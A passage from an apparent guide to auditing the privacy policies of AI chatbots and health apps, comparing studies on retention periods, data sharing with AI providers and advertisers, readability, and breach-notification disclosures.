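The models differed from those labels on 7 of 240 decisions, three times by reporting a disclosure that wasn't there and four times by missing one. Both models made the mistakes over Neurofit's terms of use and Stoic's cookie table, which account for four of the seven. GPT-5.4 also recorded the coaching app Rocky as sharing data with advertisers, because the policy mentions marketing emails and device advertising settings. Gemini missed advertising in the Wysa and Stoic policies, which contradict themselves. Both deny selling or sharing data with advertisers, but Wysa's policy describes using Meta's advertising tool, and Stoic's cookie table lists cookies for targeted advertising.

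Counted the same way, the researchers did worse than the models, with 12 errors in 240 decisions. One of them was wrong in each of the ten disagreements, and both missed one further label. But the models' seven errors included only five different mistakes. Both models made two of these, so comparing one model with the other would not have caught those two.

Read literally, the prompt also left no answer for a policy that never mentions advertising, because it told the models to answer "no" only if a policy explicitly denies advertising and nothing else suggests it. The models seem to have handled such policies anyway, but a human coder would have the same trouble with this kind of rule, so an auditor should first test her own rules on a policy that omits the topic.

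The same accuracy is unlikely on all five items in this report, because finding the name "OpenAI" in a policy is easy and none of the questions required a judgement like the one about "as long as necessary". *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) describes a harder test, in which models from three companies labelled passages from OPP-115. They matched the law students' labels 81.3% of the time where all three students had agreed and 57.7% where they had not, which is where an auditor would most want help.

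CompAI, an older program, has similar limits. In an earlier test on more than 200 policies, 92.9% of the problems it flagged were real, and it found 89.9% of the real ones. If the first rate held for the 470 app policies, about 135 of the 1,905 violations that Amaral Cejas and colleagues reported would be false alarms.

King and colleagues coded by hand because they considered language models unreliable and prone to inventing things. They were also looking for new practices specific to AI development, which earlier research might not have described. The worry about invention is weaker now, since none of the seven errors that Georgiou and colleagues found came from invented text, and an auditor can search a policy for any quotation a model gives her. Looking for new practices is still a reason to code by hand, because someone writing a prompt can only ask about practices she already has in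 mind.

A sensible approach is to have a model answer the checklist first and a person check its answers. The person can confirm a "yes" in seconds from the quotation that comes with it, but has to read the policy to confirm a "no", because companies often disclose things indirectly. When Georgiou and colleagues compared the permissions that apps request with their policies, they had to remove seven apparent omissions by hand. In one case, the Hapday app's policy mentioned tracking steps and sleep, but the model had not connected this with the phone permission it was checking.

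### Length, reading grade and hedging

A policy can answer every question on a checklist and still be too long or obscure for most people to use, so it makes sense to score the wording separately. Tao and colleagues measured length, reading grade and the share of sentences with vague words, all of which a computer can calculate.

The AI companies' policies averaged 3,346 words over all the versions in the study, from about 2,100 for ByteDance to about 5,600 for xAI. The average policy takes about 14 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Tao and colleagues calculate that the average word count is 53.6% higher than the 2019 average for general software policies, which was 2,178 words. Much of the gap may have little to do with AI, because they also cite a 2018 average of 3,200 words for popular software, and the AI companies' policies are under 5% longer than that. Length is a poor measure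 of quality, because a company can shorten its policy by leaving things out or by moving them to a help page, as Mistral did with its list of service providers.

For reading difficulty, Tao and colleagues used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the number of years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The median reading grade level was 14.77 in 2023, 15.66 in 2024 and 15.74 in the first eight months of 2025, close to the end of a four-year college degree. The median for general software was 13.2 in 2019.

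The formula measures only the length of words and sentences. "We keep your data as long as necessary" has eight words and 12 syllables and scores grade 5, which means a ten-year-old should be able to read it. A more useful sentence, with 26 words and 38 syllables, scores about 12: "We delete your conversations thirty days after you close your account, except for conversations that our safety team has flagged, which we keep for two years." A company could therefore improve its grade by removing the details that an auditor is looking for. Splitting the long sentence in two would also lower the grade without changing what the user learns. The grade is most useful for comparing two policies that disclose the same things.

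Tao and colleagues measured vagueness by counting the sentences that contain at least one word from a published list of obfuscating words, mostly adjectives and adverbs such as "sometimes". The share was 81% in 2023, 76% in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They compare this with 72% for general websites in 2021, a figure from Wagner's study, and conclude that AI companies' policies are vaguer. A three-point difference between separate collections of documents, measured four years apart, is weak evidence for that. Longer sentences are also more likely to include a listed word by chance.

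The count doesn't measure how much a sentence tells the user. It includes the hedge in "We might send your messages to Anthropic, whose model writes the replies", which names the recipient, but finds none in "We share your data with partners", which doesn't. The method also shortens words to their roots before matching them, and the standard program for this reduces "generally" and "generative" to the same root. If "generally" is on the list, each use of "generative" in an AI company's policy would also count as a hedge.

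Changes over time within one company's policy are easier to interpret, because the subject and drafting style stay roughly the same. OpenAI removed "may" from a sentence in its European policy about aggregating user data, which turned a possibility into a commitment, and later put the word back. A count of hedging words could detect this if the list includes "may". It would probably not detect Mistral's change from "best practices" to "good practices" in describing how it filters personal data. That edit also leaves the policy's length and reading grade the same, since "best" and "good" are both one-syllable words.

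## Checking how long data is kept

A company cannot lose, sell or hand over a chat it has already deleted, so the retention period limits how much harm its other practices can do. According to King and colleagues, keeping chats for years gives hackers more to steal and police and opposing lawyers more to request, and it leaves the company with a record of a person's worries and plans that it could use to profile her. They compare this with Google's former practice of storing search queries indefinitely, which Google replaced in 2020 with an 18-month default.

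### What a complete statement contains

The clause "We delete every chat after thirty days" would pass even a checklist that asks for an exact period, but it doesn't give a starting point, so a user can't work out when a particular chat will be deleted. Suppose she sends a message on 1 March 2026 and closes her account on 1 March 2028. If the thirty days run from the message, the company deletes the chat by the end of March 2026, but if they run from the account closure, it can keep the chat until the end of March 2028.

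None of the legal lists of required disclosures includes starting points or exceptions, so an auditor has to add them herself.

| Part of the statement | Question for the auditor | Invented answer that would be complete |
|---|---|---|
| Period or rule | How long, or until what event? | 18 months |
| Type of data | Does the period cover chats only, or also files, recordings and account details? | The text of chats and the files attached to them |
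| Starting point | When does the period begin? | With the last message in the chat |
| Early deletion | If the user deletes a chat herself, how soon does the company erase it? | Within 30 days |
| Exceptions | What does the company keep longer, and for how long? | Chats flagged in a safety review, for two years; anything a court or a law requires, until the duty ends; backups, for 60 extra days |
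| End of the period | Does the company delete the data or only remove the identifying details? | It erases the text, keeps no anonymized copy and tells its contractors to do the same |

Companies often use "your data" to cover everything, which makes it easy to overlook the type of data. A chatbot company may hold account details, transcripts, uploaded files, voice recordings and the notes that the chatbot carries from one conversation to the next, and it can have good reasons to keep them for different lengths of time. Tao and colleagues found nearly the same clause in Anthropic's policy and a competitor's, under which the company stores the related conversation as part of the feedback when a user rates an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If a company gives a longer period for feedback than for chats, or gives no period for feedback, rating an answer can change how long the company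 keeps the conversation.

A policy needs to state a separate retention period for each exception. A user who reads "We may keep some chats longer for safety reasons" learns that the usual period might not apply to her, but not what would trigger the exception or when it would end. Backups are a more ordinary exception. Companies copy their systems to recover from failures, and a deleted chat stays in those copies until the company overwrites them. In the invented example, an unflagged chat stays in the live system for 18 months and in the backups for up to 60 days more, so a copy can remain for about 20 months.

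When the retention period ends, some companies remove the identifying details and keep the rest. The Chinese standard that Ni and colleagues turned into a scale allows either deletion or anonymization, but anonymization is much weaker for chats because the rest of a conversation may still identify the user. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had each added a statement that they may re-identify information if necessary or required by law. "Deletes" and "de-identifies" should therefore be separate answers on a checklist. Neither removes what a model has already learned from a chat.

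### What the studies counted

Published figures on retention disclosure range from 10% to 80%, and much of the variation comes from differences in what the studies asked. The largest sample is from Cybernews, a security and technology news site that ranked 500 AI companies in 2026. It found that 65% did not clearly disclose how long they keep user data, according to Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You*.

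| Study | Policies examined | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* | 53, for health apps accredited in the UK in 2013 | The policy covers how long the company keeps data | 9 (17%) |
| Ni and colleagues | 33, for Chinese chronic disease apps in 2020 | Average over the items on the storage time limit | 35% |
| Yener and colleagues | 12, for AI health chatbots in the US | The policy gives an "exact" period | 5 (41%) |
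| Lin and colleagues | 115, for Chinese mental health apps in 2025 | The company claims that its retention period is lawful | 74 (64%) |
| Lin and colleagues | The same 115 | The company makes that claim and gives a duration | 23 (20%) |
| Tao and colleagues | 10, from nine AI companies in 2025 | The policy describes a retention period | 8 (80%) |
| Tao and colleagues | The same 10 | The policy specifies which data the period covers | 1 (10%) |
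| Cybernews, as reported by Compare the Cloud | 500, from AI companies in 2026 | The company clearly discloses how long it keeps data | 35% |

The oldest result is one of the lowest, although its test was among the easiest to pass. In July 2013, the apps were in a public library run by England's National Health Service, which had checked them for clinical safety and compliance with data protection law. The researchers coded each topic as addressed or absent, so a loose reference to retention could have counted, but only 9 of 53 policies were coded as addressing it. Another 26 apps had no policy, so the rate across all 79 apps was 11%. The rate was little better among apps that sent personal or sensitive data over the internet, at 6 of 31. Most of the policies were general ones from developers' websites, and only eight of the website policies referred to the app. Some of the nine may therefore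 have described how long the developer kept data about visitors to its website.

About twelve years later, Yener and colleagues asked a stricter question and got a higher rate, but 12 apps are too few to show an improvement. If the two groups of policies had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap this unusual about one time in nine. The two samples also came from different countries and kinds of app. The GDPR could plausibly have caused an improvement, since it began to apply in 2018 and earlier research cited by Tao and colleagues found that it changed what companies disclose about retention.

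The Chinese studies used the same 61-item scale, which puts the time limit for keeping data under "information destruction". That heading averaged 31.8% for the chronic disease apps and 49.6% for the mental health apps. These scores are easy to confuse with those for "information storage and protection", which averaged 29.4% and 50.1% but covers security measures and the handling of security incidents.

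The destruction score also covers deletion after a user closes her account, so it doesn't show what share of apps state how long they keep data. Neither does the narrower score of 35% that Ni and colleagues give for the storage time limit, because it is an average over two or more items.

Lin and colleagues report in their discussion that 74 of the 115 mental health apps claimed their retention periods complied with the law, but only 23 of those 74 gave a duration. That is 20% of all 115 apps, or about 16% when counting the 31 apps excluded because the researchers could not open their privacy policies.

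Twelve of the 74 cited a law, such as the E-Commerce Law or the Cybersecurity Law, but a user who looks up the law may still not learn when the data will be deleted, because such laws often set minimum periods. China's Cybersecurity Law, for instance, requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months, and that requirement sets no maximum.

Lin and colleagues also found that 90 of the 115 apps promised to delete or anonymize data after a user closed her account, but only two promised to tell third parties to delete their copies. In the earlier study by Ni and colleagues, 7 of 33 apps made that promise. The share fell from 21% to under 2% even though the scores under every heading rose, which suggests that the two pairs of raters may have read this item differently. By either count, most companies that promise deletion promise it only for their own servers, so an analytics firm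 or AI provider may still have the data.

### Retention in AI companies' policies

Tao and colleagues checked separately whether each of ten policies describes the retention period, gives its purpose and specifies the type of data it applies to. The policies came from nine companies, because OpenAI has a separate one for Europe. Eight described a period, nine gave a purpose, and only Mistral's specified the type of data. Cohere's gave a purpose but no period, and ByteDance's had none of the three.

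The count of eight uses a loose standard, since a description need not include a number. The count of one is probably too low, because Tao and colleagues coded only main policies here, and a company that sets out its periods in a help article got no credit. Google and Meta are not included. Still, a user who reads only the main policy will usually find something about retention without being able to tell whether it applies to her chats.

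The Cybernews figures show a similar pattern on a larger scale. DesignRush reports that 56% of the 500 companies mention retention in vague terms with no timeline. If those companies are part of the 65% that were unclear, only about 9%, or 45 companies, didn't mention it at all. A checklist that accepted any mention of retention would then have passed 91% of the companies instead of 35%.

Cybernews ranked the companies by a score from 0 to 100, calculated from four weighted categories: security, data privacy, organizational transparency and public perception. According to Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, a company with at least 75 points earns the title "AI Trustworthiness Leader of 2026". Compare the Cloud reports that, for the privacy category, researchers read all 500 policies and judged how clearly each explained the collection, sharing, use and retention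 of data. Because retention is only one part of one category, readers can learn very little about it from the total score. The companies averaged 90 points for organizational transparency, a category in which a company could do well without telling users when it deletes their chats.

Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data* notes that the ranking mainly measures public statements, and that Cybernews acknowledges it cannot verify what companies actually do. That limit does not weaken a count of disclosures. The word "clearly" is more of a problem, because over half of the companies fall into the vague group and a slightly more lenient reader could have moved many of them out of it. The sample also covers 21 categories, including office software and music tools, so the rate for health apps could be quite different. Anyone citing the 65% should first look for the rule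 that separated "clear" from "vague", how Cybernews chose the companies, and how often the readers agreed. Without these, the ranking is good evidence that vague retention clauses are common, but only weak evidence of how common they are.

### Periods at the large chatbots

King and colleagues took the retention periods they report from documents they read in May 2025, but they updated Anthropic's after it announced a change that August.

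| Company | Ordinary chats | Other periods | Keeps chats indefinitely, according to the paper's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 | Three years for chats seen by human reviewers; three days for temporary chats | No |
| Anthropic | 30 days if the user has opted out of training; otherwise five years | None given | No |
| Microsoft | No figure given | None given | No |
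| OpenAI | No fixed period | 30 days for temporary chats | Yes |
| Meta | As long as it needs the information | None given | Yes |
| Amazon | No period; the notice in the Nova chat window only warns that Amazon may retain what users submit | None given | Yes |

Anthropic keeps Claude users' data for either thirty days or five years, depending on their choice about training. The five-year period applies to anyone who leaves the setting alone. An auditor who records only one of these periods will misinform the users to whom the other applies.

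A user can set her Google account to delete chats after three months, but Google keeps a chat for three years if a human reviewer has read it. Google disconnects the reviewed chat from her account, which protects her identity to some extent but probably also means that she can't remove the reviewer's copy by deleting the chat.

OpenAI and Google do not use temporary chats for training, but both kept them after the user closed the window, Google for three days and OpenAI for thirty.

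King and colleagues make two statements about indefinite retention that seem to conflict but are compatible. Their table gives "yes" for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI and "no" for the other three companies. According to the note under the table, this row records whether a company keeps chats indefinitely or deletes them periodically, so it describes how ordinary chats are handled. In the text, they also count exceptions to normal deletion, and write that all six companies appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google, for example, could delete most chats after 18 months and still keep a few for a safety investigation.

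This reading removes the contradiction, but the broader claim still has little support. The examples that follow it include two fixed periods, Google's three years and Anthropic's five. King and colleagues quote no passage in which Google, Anthropic or Microsoft reserves the right to keep a chat indefinitely. It would be fair to cite them for three of the six companies. For the other three, an auditor should look up the exceptions herself and record any limit on each one.

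The three "yes" answers also cover different situations. Amazon's notice gives no retention period and Meta's clause is open-ended, so users of either service can't work out when their data will be deleted. OpenAI kept a chat in the account until the user deleted it. The chat would stay indefinitely if the user did nothing, but the rule is clear and would probably satisfy the GDPR's requirement to give criteria for how long data is kept. A checklist that records only whether retention is "indefinite" would not show this difference.

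Companies revise these periods, sometimes with large effects, as Anthropic did. ConductAtlas monitors the privacy policies and terms of 38 AI platforms daily and is one place to look for recent changes. An auditor should still take the figure from the company's own page and, where the period depends on a setting, as it did at Google and Anthropic, record the default.

### When a court order overrides the period

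Retention clauses commonly include an exception for legal obligations. In 2025 this exception affected a very large number of ChatGPT users at once, though readers can easily skip over it as boilerplate.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI infringed its copyright by training models on Times articles. The Times and other publishers with similar claims wanted records of ChatGPT's answers as evidence that it reproduced their work, and objected that OpenAI was deleting some of those records. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, until the court decided otherwise.

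OpenAI's policy had been to erase deleted chats and temporary chats from its systems within 30 days. The order required it to keep both. Deleted chats still disappeared from users' histories, so nothing on the screen showed that OpenAI was storing a copy. OpenAI told users in June that the order covered its free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most developers who sent data through its API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

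OpenAI argued that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place that June. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days. It kept the data it had already saved under the order.

A published deletion schedule gives a company little protection in such a dispute, because American court rules require a party to preserve relevant evidence, and to suspend routine deletion, once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. OpenAI's policy remained accurate after the order because the company had reserved the right to keep data to meet its legal obligations. But few users who read "30 days" would have expected that exception to cover people with no connection to the lawsuit.

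An auditor can't predict preservation orders, but she can check whether the company names legal duties as an exception to deletion and whether it promises to tell users when one suspends deletion. She can also check how much data the company stores, since a preservation order has little effect if the company keeps nothing. King and colleagues mention Proton, whose policy is to keep no logs of what users type or what its chatbot replies. They also note that people can run some models on their own computers, in which case no company receives the chat.

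If a court suspends a retention period, the audit record needs the dates of the suspension, because chats from those months may have been handled differently from the rest. For ChatGPT, the entry could read: "Deleted chats: erased within 30 days, copy of help page saved. Suspended by court order from 13 May to 26 September 2025; OpenAI still held saved data after that date."

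## Checking who receives the data

A retention period covers only the copies that the company holds. If the company passes a chat to another firm, that firm's copy has its own retention period and security. The journaling app Rosebud names three AI companies in its policy, so a single journal entry may exist on four systems, as Georgiou and colleagues point out.

Nearly every policy has a clause about sharing. An auditor can sort what it discloses into four levels.

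| Level | What the user learns | Invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Data leaves the company | "We may share your data with third parties." |
| Purpose | Why it leaves | "We share your data to run and improve our service." |
| Category | What kind of company receives it | "We share your data with companies that supply AI models." |
| Name | Which company receives it | "We share your data with OpenAI." |

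A policy can reach the last level and still do badly on an earlier one. Rosebud names its AI companies but gives their purpose as "advanced computational tasks, including but not limited to, artificial intelligence operations", and few readers would realize from this that the companies process their journal entries. An auditor should therefore record each level separately, along with the type of data each recipient gets. A clause covering all of this could be short: "We send the text of your messages, without your name or email address, to OpenAI, whose model writes the replies."

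### What policies say about sharing

Tao and colleagues examined the same ten AI company policies for data sharing as for retention. All ten described the circumstances in which data reaches a third party and gave a purpose. Only four (those of xAI, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 Labs) identified the third party, and only three (those of xAI, Alibaba and AI21 Labs) specified the type of data it receives.

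The count of four leaves out at least one company, Mistral, that had been quite specific about who receives user data. By mid-December 2024, Mistral had added two recipients to its policy: Black Forest Labs, which generates images and had access to both the user's request and the result, and the search company Brave, which had access to the request. The count excluded Mistral because the company had moved its list of providers to its Trust Center by then.

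Health apps also do well on general statements. *Multipurpose Mobile Apps for Mental Health in Chinese App Stores* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) covers 40 apps that combine services such as counselling and self-assessment, found in a December 2020 search. Of the 33 that linked to a policy, 30 (91%) described how the company shares, transfers and publicly discloses data, while only 16 explained how it stores data. "Sharing, transfer and public disclosure" is close to a heading in the Chinese national standard that Ni and colleagues turned into a scale, so many companies were probably following a template. The 91% shows that the policies covered this topic, but not whether they named any recipients.

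LaMonica, Roberts and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Practices of Health Information Technologies*, reviewed 34 apps and websites offered to young people through an Australian mental health platform. Of the policies, 32 (94%) stated how and why the company uses data. They also report that 27 of the tools (79%) share data with "relevant" third parties, including partners, suppliers, collaborators, advisers and business associates.

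The 79% counts tools whose companies share data. It is not a disclosure rate, since a policy that clearly promised never to share anything would have lowered it. The category of "relevant" third parties is also very broad. One researcher did most of the reviewing, with help from an intern, so nobody measured whether a second reader would have judged the same recipients relevant. Four tools shared data with recipients that the team judged irrelevant, such as Facebook. Only one tool let users change their sharing preferences, and they had to email the company to do it.

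Companion apps do no better, although people tell them a great deal. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the policies and terms of six romantic AI services, three Western and three Chinese. All six acknowledged sharing data with third parties. The policies for Replika and Grok, whose maker xAI offers a companion character called Ani, had the clearest lists of categories of recipient, such as service providers, affiliates and law enforcement. The Chinese policies generally listed similar categories. Nomi's policy stated only that the company may share information as needed for "core functionality", without identifying any recipients.

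Zhan and colleagues found that none of the six gave detailed criteria for when sharing happens. That seems to contradict Tao and colleagues, who credited every policy, including xAI's, with describing the circumstances. Both teams seem to have read xAI's policy of July 2025, so the difference is probably that Tao and colleagues accepted a description, whereas Zhan and colleagues wanted a rule that users could apply to their own cases. Tao and colleagues also credited xAI with identifying its third parties, but Zhan and colleagues describe the same policy as listing categories. The count of four out of ten is therefore best treated as a maximum for main policies that name companies.

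A service's terms of use can also allow broader sharing than its privacy policy does. Zhan and colleagues report that Grok's terms give xAI a license to share users' content for "any purpose", which conflicts with the narrower list in its privacy policy. An auditor who finds such a conflict should quote both passages, since a user can't know which one the company would rely on.

### Outside AI providers

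The newest kind of recipient is the company whose model writes the replies. Many new AI products are "wrappers", which add their own features to a model such as ChatGPT or Claude. A wrapper has to send the user's words to the model's operator, so the operator receives the most sensitive data the app collects.

Georgiou and colleagues found that 14 of the 25 mental health and coaching apps they studied mentioned third-party AI in their policies, but only five named the provider. Yana and Youper named OpenAI, and Aura named Anthropic. Stoic named both, along with Google's Gemini. Rosebud named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq, a company that runs other developers' models on its own chips. The other nine used phrases such as "AI services" or "large language models".

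The count of 14 apps that mention AI should be 15 of 25 apps, or 14 of 24 policies, because Headspace and Headspace Care have the same policy but only Headspace is on the list. The number that name a provider is still five, but with a sample this small, the share of similar apps that do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

Users also need to know what data the provider receives. According to Georgiou and colleagues' summary, six of the 14 policies specify that messages or journal entries go to the AI provider, while the rest refer more loosely to user data or emotional data. Only two of the 25 apps, Rosebud and Aura, tell users both that their own words go to an outside AI company and which company it is.

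Eleven apps had no mention of third-party AI. Some of them have no chatbot, so the omission is unremarkable, but Talkie, Ash and Neurofit are built around one. These three may have no outside AI provider to disclose, because a company can run its own model on its own servers. Researchers usually can't check this from the phone, because they can see messages go to the app's own servers but can't follow them any further.

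The startup Slingshot AI makes Ash, a mental health chatbot. Its co-founder, Daniel Reid Cahn, told Healthcare Brew that Ash's earlier privacy policy disclosed partnerships with outside companies but didn't name companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. In November 2025, Apple began requiring developers to get users' "explicit permission" before sharing their data with third-party AI. Slingshot responded in early 2026 by adding a notice to the sign-up process.

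According to the new notice, Ash may send users' messages to OpenAI, Anthropic and other named partners to generate responses, and these partners won't store the conversations or train on them. The user then ticks a box to consent. The notice covers all four levels and adds the type of data and two limits on its use, so it is more complete than any clause about AI providers in the policies that Georgiou and colleagues quote.

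However, the privacy policy they downloaded in July 2026, months after the notice appeared, still didn't mention third-party AI, so someone who read only the policy would miss the names shown at sign-up. Georgiou and colleagues studied the Android app, and Apple's rule applies only to apps in its own store, so an auditor would also have to check whether Android users see the same notice. Slingshot could remove the uncertainty by copying two sentences from the notice into the policy.

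On 15 November 2026, Georgiou and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of all 25 apps. Hapday, a life-coaching app whose policy had referred to AI only in general terms, replied that it should have named its outside services. On 18 November it published a new policy that lists its analytics companies and its AI providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and explains what data each may get and why. This raised the number of apps naming a provider from five to six. Hapday's quick correction suggests that at least some omissions come from inattention, since a company that wanted to hide its suppliers would be unlikely to list them three days after an email from a university.

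A policy's list of companies can be incomplete, but leaving out a model's developer may not be a serious gap. Georgiou and colleagues saw the Rosebud app download a file listing the models it uses, including Google's Gemma, though Rosebud's policy doesn't mention Google. Anyone can download and run Gemma, so Groq could be running it without Google receiving any data. Users need to know who runs the model, and a policy that gives only the model's name may leave that unclear.

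DuckDuckGo's terms for Duck.ai, which gives people access to several companies' chatbots, list Anthropic, Azure OpenAI, OpenAI and together.ai as providers. The terms introduce these names with "for example", so an auditor could fairly record them and note that the list is open-ended. DuckDuckGo also states that it removes identifying metadata, such as the user's IP address, before passing a prompt on.

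### Whether the law requires names

Read literally, Article 13 of the GDPR lets a company choose between naming the recipients of the data and giving only their categories.

The EU's privacy regulators have read the article more strictly. In guidelines on transparency, which Georgiou and colleagues quote, they wrote that the information "will generally be the named recipients", so that people know exactly who has their data. A company that gives categories instead should be as specific as possible about the type of recipient. By that standard, "third parties" and "service providers" are too vague, and "companies that supply AI models" comes closer. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them would investigate a complaint.

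The EU Court of Justice dealt with a related question in January 2023, in case C-154/21. Someone had asked Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, who had received their personal data. The company replied that it offered data to business customers for marketing, without naming them. During the lawsuit it listed categories of recipient, such as advertisers, IT companies and charities. The Austrian courts at first sided with the company, because Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to see their data, mentions "recipients or categories of recipient".

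The Court of Justice disagreed and held that a company must give the actual identity of the recipients to a person who asks for it. The company is exempt only if it cannot identify them, for instance because it doesn't yet know who they will be, or if it can show that the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The Court reasoned that people need this information to check whether a company has handled their data lawfully and to use their other rights, such as correction and deletion. It also distinguished Article 15, which gives people a right to demand information, from Articles 13 and 14, which only oblige a company to provide it.

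The judgment therefore doesn't require a company to name recipients in its privacy policy. A company covered by the GDPR can list "providers of AI models" there and still have to name OpenAI to any user who asks. An auditor should check separately whether the policy names the recipients and whether the company names them on request.

Californians have a weaker fallback because the CCPA's right to know covers categories of third parties, and even those can be hard to get. Samarin and colleagues (2023, cited in Georgiou et al.) recorded the traffic of 109 apps and sent the developers requests under the law. Only 36% of the developers who responded disclosed the required categories of recipients.

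### The case for names in the policy

A privacy policy that names recipients lets a user see where her data will go before she types anything, while an answer to an Article 15 request comes after the company has sent the data on. A user who doesn't know which AI provider has her messages can't ask it to delete them, as Georgiou and colleagues point out for the nine apps with generic wording. Names also let researchers check the company's account by looking for traffic to a recipient such as OpenAI, which they can't do if the policy says only "AI services".

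Companies could compile a list of recipients without much difficulty. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a contractor that handles data for a business customer must get the customer's authorization before hiring further contractors, so the business customer can find out who they are. A consumer who shares personal information with the same company's chatbot may see only a category of recipient.

A company can argue against naming its suppliers because they change. An app may switch models from month to month or use different ones for different tasks, and an outdated name misleads users more than an accurate category does. Long lists also burden readers. Georgiou and colleagues found 21 trackers inside Talkie, and a policy that listed them all would be hard to use unless it grouped them by function.

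A more serious objection is that knowing the provider's name may not help the user much. Georgiou and colleagues argue that she can use it to look up how the provider handles data. But OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't apply to content that OpenAI processes for business customers, including those who use its API, the connection through which apps reach its models. Anthropic's policy has a similar exclusion for apps that run on Claude. What happens to her messages depends on the contract between the app's maker and the provider, which she normally can't read. Even the app's maker may not know the details. One expert told Healthcare Brew that companies that build wrappers, which are apps that run on another company's model, can't always answer questions about data on that company's behalf.

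The names of recipients also cover only the first transfer of data. LaMonica and colleagues cite a review in which 24 health-related apps shared data with 55 companies and other entities, some of which passed it to a further 216.

These objections are good reasons to give more than a name, but they don't justify leaving it out. The worry about long lists matters little for AI providers, because none of the five policies that Georgiou and colleagues found named more than three. Adding a sentence to the policy on what the contract allows, as Slingshot did in its sign-up notice, answers the objection about contracts better than omitting the name. For hosting, email and payment companies, a specific category with a link to a current list seems enough. An auditor who adopts this position should say so, because current law doesn't require it.

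### Advertising in chatbots

Advertisers have only recently become an obvious recipient of chatbot data. Tao and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI companies' policies played down advertising because the services didn't depend on it. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* (2026), the US policy dated 30 April was the first in which OpenAI stated that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with outside marketing partners.

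People on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, see the ads. The table compares the 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) with the 24 August version of its *Europe privacy policy* (2026).

| Question | US policy | Europe policy |
|---|---|---|
| What does OpenAI use to choose ads? | Personal data, subject to the user's settings | With consent: past chats, the user's ad history and data from advertisers. Otherwise: the current chat, location, time of day and type of device |
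| What do advertisers receive about the ads? | No specific statement | Aggregate reports, such as views or clicks |
| What does OpenAI receive from advertisers? | Possibly data such as purchases | Data that could include purchases |
| Does OpenAI send data out to advertise itself on other sites? | Yes, "limited information" to "select marketing partners" | No such partners listed |
| Does the policy name any advertiser or partner? | No | No |

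OpenAI's European policy is more specific about chats. A user in Europe who declines personalized ads can still see generic ones, which OpenAI chooses using the current conversation. To avoid ads altogether, she has to pay for the Plus or Pro plan or accept a free version with tighter limits.

Companies that advertise inside ChatGPT get only totals and have no access to chats, memories or personal details, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. But when OpenAI advertises its own products on other companies' sites, it sends out data about individual people. OpenAI says on a help page that "social networks and large advertising platforms" receive identifiers such as a cookie ID, an IP address or a hashed email address, plus basic facts such as whether the person has signed up for the free plan.

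Hashing turns an email address into a random-looking string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, so a social network that already has the address can hash its own copy and find the matching account. OpenAI says these identifiers do not show a user's real-life identity, but it also says that partners can use them to match the user to an account she has with them. The company that receives the string may therefore know who she is.

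A company that promises not to sell data may still share it with advertisers. OpenAI states in its US policy that it doesn't sell personal data, but also that it may share limited data for targeted advertising, which users can refuse in their settings. These statements can both be true because the CCPA treats "sharing" as a separate legal category. A checklist with the single item "sells data to advertisers" would miss this practice.

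The most reassuring promise, that OpenAI doesn't share conversations or uploaded files with its marketing partners, is on the help page. The US policy refers only to "limited information". An auditor should cite the help page for that promise and save a copy.

Other services are often vaguer. The error rates that Georgiou and colleagues report imply that at least 22 of the 24 policies they studied mention advertising or marketing partners in some form. But a mention can be as general as "marketing partners", and the policy of Talkie, which shows ads to free users, names none of the advertising networks that the researchers saw it contact. Zhan and colleagues found that, among romantic AI services, Replika and Maoxiang list marketing as a purpose and Grok's policy rules it out. Others don't mention marketing, and for those an auditor should record "not stated" rather than "no".

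## Checking whether users will be told of a breach

In a breach, users' data reaches someone the company did not choose or had no permission to share it with. Users often can't find out unless the company tells them, so an auditor checks whether the privacy policy promises to notify them.

Two small studies outside China found few such promises. In 2025, Yener and colleagues audited 12 AI health chatbots and found no clear statement about breaches in any of their policies. In 2021, LaMonica and colleagues judged that eight of 34 health apps and websites (24%) adequately explained how the company would respond to a breach.

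Chinese apps have much higher rates. Lin and colleagues found that 74 of 115 mental health apps (64%) described how the company would notify users after a security incident. *Privacy Policy Compliance of Mobile Sports and Health Apps in China* (Guo and Chen, 2026) has the largest sample, with the policies of 286 apps downloaded in August 2025. Of these, 159 (56%) included a notification procedure.

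| Study | Policies examined | What counted as a yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | 33, for Chinese chronic disease apps | The company will tell users about a security incident | 30% |
| LaMonica and colleagues | 34, for health tools on an Australian platform | The policy adequately explains the response to a breach | 8 (24%) |
| Yener and colleagues | 12, for AI health chatbots in the US | The policy has a clear statement about what happens after a breach | 0 |
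| Lin and colleagues | 115, for Chinese mental health apps | The policy describes how the company notifies users | 74 (64%) |
| Lin and colleagues | The same 115 | The company promises accurate reports to regulators | 68 (59%) |
| Lin and colleagues | The same 115 | The company accepts legal responsibility for incidents | 24 (21%) |
| Guo and Chen | 286, for Chinese sports and health apps | The policy has a procedure for notifying people of an incident | 159 (56%) |
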